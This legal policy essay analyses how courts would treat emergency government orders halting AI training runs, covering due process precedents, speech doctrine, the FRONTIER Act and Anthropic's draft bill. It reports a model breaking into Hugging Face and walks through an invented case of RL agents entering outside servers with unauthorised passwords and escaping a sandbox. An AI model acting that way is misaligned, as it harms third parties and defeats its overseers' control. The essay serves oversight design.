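The argument fails when the model is already acting outside its limits. Hugging Face was not a customer of the model that broke into its systems, so a ban on releasing that model would not have protected it. Under OpenAI's new rules, if its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator with equally good evidence could hardly be unreasonable for acting within hours. But if the developer has already paused the run, most of the need for an order without a hearing disappears.

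The government might also argue that a warning would let the developer copy the weights to another country. Weights are much easier to move than the yacht in *Calero-Toledo*, but under *Hesai* the government would need a particular reason to fear that this developer would move them. A large company with public commitments and thousands of employees seems unlikely to smuggle out its own model, though a small group that had already lied to inspectors might.

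A judge would therefore probably uphold an immediate halt of a few days if the agency had specific evidence of a continuing breach and a statute that covered it. A ninety-day halt would be much harder to defend. The Court in *Mallen* accepted a wait that long, but the man was under indictment and his bank stayed open. This order would cost a developer about $2 billion and might rest on a test the agency ran itself. If the agency's only concern was misuse after release, the developer should have a hearing before any halt.

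### Is training a form of speech?

The First Amendment could change the analysis, because courts presume that prior restraints (government orders that forbid speech in advance) are unlawful. But a developer would first have to show that stopping its computers restrains speech.

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is the best-known case about computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, but export rules required a licence. A federal district court ruled for him in 1996, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules restrained scientific expression without adequate safeguards. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding. Its reasoning was also narrow, because it relied on Bernstein's source code being a text that other researchers could read and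 that he used to explain his ideas.

The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code but that a court should also consider what the code does. The Second Circuit took much the same view in 2001. Judges have often upheld restrictions on software because of its function, including a registration requirement for sellers of trading software and an indictment for exporting a program that simulated a nuclear reactor.

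Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them, discuss them and teach them to students, but probably not model weights, because nobody uses billions of numbers to explain an idea to a colleague. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine reads. They expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's own protected speech, but not to treat the model as a speaker with rights.

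The government has a good argument that training a model is conduct rather than speech. Someone who may not run a program on 100,000 chips can still publish it and lecture on it. The developer could answer that a printing press is also a machine, and that the government could not avoid the First Amendment by stopping the press instead of banning the book. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order that had shut down a newspaper. Stopping a company from training a model looks a little like stopping a press if people use models mainly to produce language.

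The comparison is weaker when the order has nothing to do with what the model might say. A newspaper has an obvious complaint if it is closed for its articles, but not if it is closed because its building is on fire. Stopping a run because the model had broken into another company's servers would be more like closing the newspaper because of the fire, while stopping it because the model might express unwelcome political views would be much more like closing the newspaper for its articles.

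### How would speech protection change the procedure?

If a court treated the order as a restriction on speech, it would next ask whether the order depended on content. A rule is content-neutral if it applies regardless of topic or viewpoint, as security requirements for training computers probably would. The government must show that a content-neutral rule is substantially related to an important interest. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for events in parks, the Supreme Court held that content-neutral permit systems do not need the special safeguards that apply to censorship. If the order were content-neutral, the ordinary due process rules would therefore still largely determine when the developer got a hearing.

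A test of whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to classify, because it concerns the content of text. Mark and Scher think a court might apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They find some support for the government in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution. The Court did not require proof that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States.

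A licensing system that restricts speech also has to meet the requirements of *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. Together with related cases, it requires four safeguards, as Mark and Scher summarize them:

1. clear standards for approving or refusing permission;
2. a prompt decision;
3. access to judicial review;
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

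*Freedman* also required the censor to approve the film or go to court within a short, specified time. Under that rule, an AI regulator would have to start the court case itself, prove that the halt was justified and let the run resume if it missed the deadline. With temporary orders against banks, by contrast, the bank has to sue. A 90-day wait for an agency decision, as in *Mallen*, would almost certainly be too long.

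The strictest rules apply when the government forbids publication outright. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test that later courts took from the case requires "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin found that the government had met this test and barred a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

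*Progressive* would help the government less than its subject might suggest. A judge, not an agency, issued that order, and the government could point to a weapon whose effects everyone knew. Mark and Scher observed in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. The break-in at Hugging Face is now better evidence of danger, but it was far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb. *Progressive* is also more relevant to an order forbidding researchers to publish a training method than to one stopping their computers.

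A court would most likely treat an order about security or loss of control as a restriction on conduct, or at most as a content-neutral restriction on speech. Mark and Scher nevertheless advise policymakers to assume that the First Amendment gives AI strong protection. That is sensible advice for anyone drafting a statute. Requiring the agency to go to court within a few days could save the order if courts held that training is speech, and would burden the government little if they didn't.

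## What procedure could stop a training run within hours and hold up in court?

Congress could design a summary stop order for AI training in several ways. It could make the agency go to court within days, let the agency act alone and hold a hearing later, require a judge's approval before training stops, or have developers agree in advance to stop on request. No court has ruled on any of these procedures for AI, so predictions about them are inferred from the cases on banks, reactors, mines and pharmacies.

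### Four ways to stop a run

| Design | Banking or nuclear feature it borrows | Time to stop a run | Main risk of abuse | Likely fate in court (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency order with a later hearing | Bank orders that bind on service; NRC orders that stay in force during a challenge | Under an hour once an official signs | The agency gains from delay | Good if the hearing comes within days, doubtful after weeks |
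| Short hold that lapses unless a judge extends it | The bank's ten-day window, with the duty to sue moved to the agency | Under an hour once an official signs | Brief holds on weak evidence | The best of the fast designs |
| Ex parte court order obtained first | The Federal Reserve's asset freeze against De La Garza | Several hours, perhaps longer at night | The judge hears only one side | Good if the danger is urgent |
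| Advance consent | Banks' consent orders and charter conditions | Minutes | Consent given under pressure | Good for a negotiated agreement, weaker for a standard licence term |

An agency order followed by a hearing has the most precedent behind it, including *Spiegel* and *Hodel*. Its weakness is that once the computers are off, the agency has far less reason to hurry than the company does. Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department for 18 days before it could offer Fable 5 again, and the NRC's board took six weeks to rule on Joseph Shea's motion.

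A short hold puts the time pressure on the agency. An official signs an order that expires after, say, 72 hours unless a federal judge extends it, so training resumes if the agency cannot assemble a case by then. The time limit also caps the cost of a mistaken order, at about $70 million for a run that fills a 1-gigawatt site.

The short hold faces two serious objections. A judge who has three days to learn about an unfamiliar technology, and a vivid idea of what might go wrong, will probably extend most holds. An official could also use a baseless hold to punish a company, since even a three-day stop can do harm at a bad moment. The official would at least have to defend the order before a judge that week, which nobody had to do for Commerce's June letter.

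If the agency has to go to court first, a judge from outside the agency reviews the order and can hear both sides soon afterwards, as happened in De La Garza's case. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits a restraining order issued without notice to 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period. But government lawyers would need a few hours to prepare sworn statements and find an available judge, and a model that was already breaking into other companies' computers could continue in the meantime. As *Good* showed, an order signed by a judge can still violate due process if nothing is urgent. Going to court first is better suited to a danger that is a day or two away, such as a planned stage of training that would give a model access to the internet.

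Advance consent would be the fastest procedure. A developer would promise, in a licence or a separate agreement, to pause a run as soon as a named official reported a defined alarm. The agreement could also make a company's internal rule enforceable, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for disproving an alarm. Companies can waive a hearing by contract. In *D. H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick Co.* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a waiver that a company had agreed to knowingly, with lawyers' advice, in return for easier payment terms.

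Congress could not safely get the same result by putting the clause in every licence. *Fahey* held a savings association to the conditions of its charter, but *Loudermill* later ruled that a statute creating a property interest cannot also set an inadequate procedure for taking it away. A negotiated clause is stronger, provided the government did not use a threat to get it.

Mark and Scher discuss a licensing system in which regulators would approve both training and release, and developers would have to make a safety case before development began. That would be a natural time to negotiate a stop clause. They also think AI systems, like nuclear reactors, will need accident-prevention features, such as air-gapping, which keeps a computer off outside networks. A regulator could add a tested way to pause a run.

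Congress could combine these designs. A developer that had signed a stop clause would pause training after a call. A 72-hour hold would apply to any developer that had not signed or that refused to pause.

### What would the statute need?

The statute should first define the events that justify a hold. It could compare when the harm would occur with how long a fix would take, as in *Hodel*, and add events that an inspector can observe, such as a model in training entering a computer it was not allowed to reach or disabling its monitoring. If an earlier rule already required logs or tests, their absence could be a separate ground, as missing records are for banks under section 1818(c)(3). A trigger based on what a model might be able to do next month would be much harder to apply within hours.

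The standard of evidence should rise with the length of the halt. The NRC's standard, adequate evidence, is reasonable for the first 72 hours. To extend the halt, the agency should have to persuade a judge that the danger is more likely than not to continue. No case requires this exact progression, but it fits the *Mathews* balancing test, because a longer halt harms the developer more and gives the agency more time to investigate.

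Several other parts are more straightforward:

| Part | Rule for a 72-hour hold | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A senior official, or a named deputy at night and on weekends, who did not carry out the inspection and will not hear the objections | *Goldberg* requires a neutral decision-maker |
| Written reasons | Two or three pages, served with the order, with the main evidence attached | Courts review the reasons an agency had when it acted |
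| Scope | The dangerous run only; other runs, tests and safety monitoring continue | In *Adya*, the DEA could not justify a broader order |
| Checkpoints | The developer saves the latest one if it can do so safely, restricts access and deletes nothing | The developer can resume a paused run |
| Deadlines | The developer gets the evidence within 24 hours, a judge rules within 72 hours, and a full hearing follows within 14 days | *Barchi* required a prompt hearing after a short suspension |
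| Burden of proof | The agency bears it throughout | The NRC's staff already have to persuade the board |
| Expiry | Automatic, with no second hold on the same evidence | *Sloan* barred the SEC from renewing a ten-day order |

The developer should keep the checkpoints itself. If officials took copies, that would create trade secret problems and invite the Fourth Amendment argument that succeeded in *Al Haramain*.

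If there is time, the official should call the developer before signing the order to ask whether the log is genuine, whether anyone authorized the activity, and whether it has stopped. The call adds no danger if the developer agrees to pause the run while they talk. An official who skips the call should record how a warning would do harm in that particular case, as *Hesai* requires, and not just that AI is dangerous.

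Secret evidence should rarely be a problem, because most of the evidence about a training run will come from the developer's own logs. If the case depends on classified intelligence, the agency could use one of the substitutes from *Al Haramain*, such as an unclassified summary. A statute could also go further than current law and forbid judges from extending a hold based solely on evidence that nobody outside the government has had a chance to answer.

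If penalties were suspended while a developer challenged an order in good faith, the developer could sue and keep training. The statute could instead require the developer to stop the named run first, then suspend penalties for anything the developer reasonably disputes, such as whether the order also covers a second run on the same machines. The named run would stay stopped, and the developer could get a court ruling without having to risk large fines, the problem the Supreme Court identified in *Ex parte Young*.

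### What could replace the indictment in *Mallen*?

The best available substitute for *Mallen*'s grand jury is probably an outside evaluator who works inside the laboratory and can check the evidence before an official signs the stop order.

Two companies began arrangements of this kind in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to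 delay publication.

Unlike bank examiners, METR does not work for the regulator. That makes its evidence more useful under *Mallen*, because the Court wanted assurance from someone other than the agency issuing the order. *Gilbert* required little independence, and an evaluator with no tie to the government should easily have enough.

Critics object that a company may choose, and sometimes pay, the people who check it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, raised this objection to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which evaluators could certify themselves. In Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Bullock predicts that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits". This is a strong objection to treating an evaluator's approval as proof of safety, but a weaker one to acting on a warning,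 because an evaluator that reports a paying client acts against its own financial interest. A regulator should therefore give considerable weight to an evaluator's warning and very little to the absence of one.

The government can also have too much influence over evaluators. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest developers to hire verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. Commerce would have to revoke an organization's licence if models the organization had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the failure and recommended a suitable fix. That would give verifiers a reason to raise the alarm too often. Commerce would also issue the stop orders, so a developer could argue that the verifier depended on the department it was supposed to check.

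The bill would protect verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to prevent, but apparently not from a developer's lawsuit over a false alarm. This might make some verifiers hesitate to raise an alarm. A statute should also protect honest warnings and override any confidentiality agreement that would delay an urgent report to the regulator.

Even a good evaluator lacks the safeguards of a grand jury, which has a legally defined size, takes evidence under oath and votes. A few evaluators may all depend on the same test, and a single evaluator, METR, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. To help address this, two evaluators from different organizations could sign sworn statements about what they found in the logs, and the official would decide whether those facts justify a halt. Using another government office, such as Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation,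 would help less.

Evaluators can provide the independent check for the first hours, and a judge can after that. Neither *Spiegel* nor the cases it relied on required an outside check in every emergency, so a regulator without an evaluator on site would not automatically lose in court, but it would have a weaker case and should expect to go before a judge sooner.

### Commerce decides: the FRONTIER Act

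The FRONTIER Act uses the agency-order design and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend all or part of a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This wording would remove most of the doubt about whether Congress had authorized the government to stop training.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

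The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which binds on service. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger left no time, and would then have to offer the chance to fix it promptly afterwards. The order would have to:

- identify the model;
- describe the dangerous activity;
- state the conditions for ending the order;
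- describe any corrective action that could remove the danger.

A second provisional order against the same activity would require materially different facts.

| Event | Developer asks for a hearing on day 1 | Developer asks on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary must rule on the challenge | By day 31 | By day 40 |
| Provisional order lapses at the latest | Day 38 | Day 45 |
| A final order issued that day would end | Day 128 | Day 135 |

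The Secretary could renew a final order for further periods of up to 90 days after making a new finding each time.

These safeguards are substantial, but the bill keeps the developer out of court for a long time. No court could review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary instead let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court would ever review it in the ordinary way. Over those 45 days, a developer whose run filled a 1-gigawatt site would lose about $1.05 billion of computing.

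The bill preserves court claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. This exception less clearly covers a developer who accepts the statute but says the Secretary applied it unfairly. A judge might read it broadly to avoid leaving that developer without a court to hear the claim.

The FRONTIER Act's main weakness under existing precedent is how long developers must wait to get to court. Judge Rymer's view of *Spiegel* depended on the banker's ability to get to court quickly, and the mine operators in *Hodel* could sue if the Secretary of the Interior refused them early relief, a decision that took at most five days. Developers could also request early relief under the Act, but the Secretary of Commerce could take 14 days to answer, and they could not sue over a refusal. The 45-day limit is shorter than the 90 days in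 *Mallen*, so the procedure might survive a challenge to the statute as a whole. But an order issued without notice, on Commerce's own evidence, would still be vulnerable by its fourth or fifth week. Giving developers the same right banks have to go to court within ten days would remove much of this risk.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. The phrase matches the NRC's standard, but the bill does not define it. The NRC holds a full hearing afterward, while the developer would get only this one. A final order would need a fuller written finding, but a judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A developer could therefore lose more than four months of training without the government ever proving that the danger was more likely real than not. The Secretary would also make the final decision on a challenge to the Secretary's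 own order, although another official could conduct the hearing.

The bill would give the developer all the information the Secretary relied on. It makes no exception for classified evidence in the hearing, so the government might avoid using intelligence even when it is the best evidence available.

Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The fine alone might not make a large developer stop, because leaving a full 1-gigawatt site idle costs more than that per day, but the threat of up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation probably would. But the bill does not suspend penalties during a good-faith challenge. Read literally, it would also have a court enforce a provisional order that the court had no power to review. A developer would cite *Ex parte Young* against that.

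The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. A run that would use 10²⁷ operations over 90 days at a steady rate would not pass that threshold until day 9, so the developer could argue that an order issued before then came too early. The bill's definition of a developer includes one that has "initiated the training" of such a model, which supports the government, but counting planned computing would be simpler. Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations in its Advanced AI Framework, and noted that a capability threshold might eventually make sense because dangerous models may need less computing.

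The other gap is that a developer must report some incidents the Secretary cannot act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. A developer must report losing control of a model even if nobody is harmed, but the Secretary could stop the run only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. An agent that has entered one outside server may not meet that test, even though a short hold would be most useful at that point. A high threshold is sensible for an order lasting months, but a 72-hour hold could reasonably have a lower one.

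### A court decides: Anthropic's draft

Anthropic argued in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026 gave that authority to a court. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. A judge in Washington, D.C. would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

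The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) also reported these damage and casualty thresholds. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours.

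Hashim reported that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the government's whole case would be about it, but a statute that lists only one side's harms encourages judges to give those harms more weight.

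An order under this draft would be strong on appeal because an independent judge would already have examined the evidence. But the process could be too slow. An evaluator could lawfully wait three days before telling Commerce about the danger, and a petition filed on Friday afternoon might not stop anything until Monday. The draft also covers a model's "release or use", which may not include training. The government could argue that a model running code during reinforcement learning is in use, but pretraining would be harder to describe that way.

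Anthropic has said it will revise parts of its draft bill. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the text left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. Some of the company's ideas about pacing AI development were too new to put into legislative language.

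Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that Commerce has stopped by mistake might wait more than a month for a judge, while under Anthropic's draft a dangerous model would keep running until a judge ruled. A 72-hour hold followed by a court decision would reduce both problems, and Congress could add this procedure to either bill without rewriting the rest.

### From the inspector's finding to the ruling on a stay

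Suppose Congress has created a 72-hour hold with these safeguards. The events and rulings that follow are invented, but the reasoning comes from the earlier cases.

At 1:40 p.m. on a Friday, a government inspector reading the network logs of a reinforcement learning run finds that some of the AI agents have logged in to an outside software company's server with a password nobody gave them. An evaluator who works in the building checks the original logs and confirms this at 2:15. Both sign sworn statements about what the logs show, without speculating about what the model might do later.

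At 2:30 a duty official who had no part in the inspection calls the developer's head of security, who confirms that the logs are genuine and that nobody authorized the login. The head of security blocks the server's address at 2:50 and asks for time to investigate. The official agrees to wait half an hour. At 3:10 the agents log in to a second company's server.

The call has strengthened the government's case, because the developer had a chance to fix the problem and its fix failed. At 3:35 the official signs a three-page order that halts this run for 72 hours. The order explains why blocking individual addresses is not enough and requires the developer to keep its logs and latest checkpoint. The developer's other runs can continue. The developer receives the order at 3:40 and stops the run at 3:55, two and a quarter hours after the inspector's finding. The run was using a quarter of a 1-gigawatt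 site, so the halt costs about $5.8 million a day.

On Saturday morning the government sends the developer all its evidence and asks the federal district court in Washington to extend the hold for 14 days. On Sunday the developer files a sworn statement that it has found and closed the gap in its network. It also lets the evaluator test the repair on a small, isolated copy of the system, and the agents get out in two of twenty attempts.

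The judge hears both sides by video on Monday at 10 a.m. The developer's chief engineer argues that the two escapes used a method that would not work on the full system, but the evaluator isn't sure. At 2 p.m., less than two hours before the hold would lapse, the judge finds it more likely than not that the danger continues and extends the order. The judge also narrows it to let the developer run the model on machines with no outside connection.

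The developer appeals and asks for a stay, which the appeals court refuses on Wednesday afternoon. The developer is unlikely to win, because a statute covers the breach, the official gave reasons at the time, an outsider confirmed the evidence, and a judge heard both sides within three days. It has lost about $29 million so far, which it probably cannot recover from the government but can survive. The companies whose servers the agents entered would face further harm if the run resumed, and a stay would also be against the public interest.

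A second case has the same facts, except that the developer's monitoring system had already paused the run at 1:45 p.m., before anyone called. The head of security says so at 2:30, and there is no second login. The official worries that the developer might restart the run over the weekend and signs the order anyway.

The evidence of the first break-in is just as good, but there is no longer a need to act quickly. The official could have asthe developer for a written promise not to restart without a day's notice, and has no evidence that the developer would have refused or broken it. On Monday the judge asks what harm would occur before an ordinary hearing, and the government's lawyer cannot answer. The judge refuses to extend the hold, and it lapses at 3:40 p.m.

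If the statute had let the agency issue the order first and hold a hearing later, the developer would have had to ask for a stay and prove irreparable harm. A company that had already paused the run voluntarily would have had difficulty proving that, so the same unjustified order might have stayed in force for weeks.
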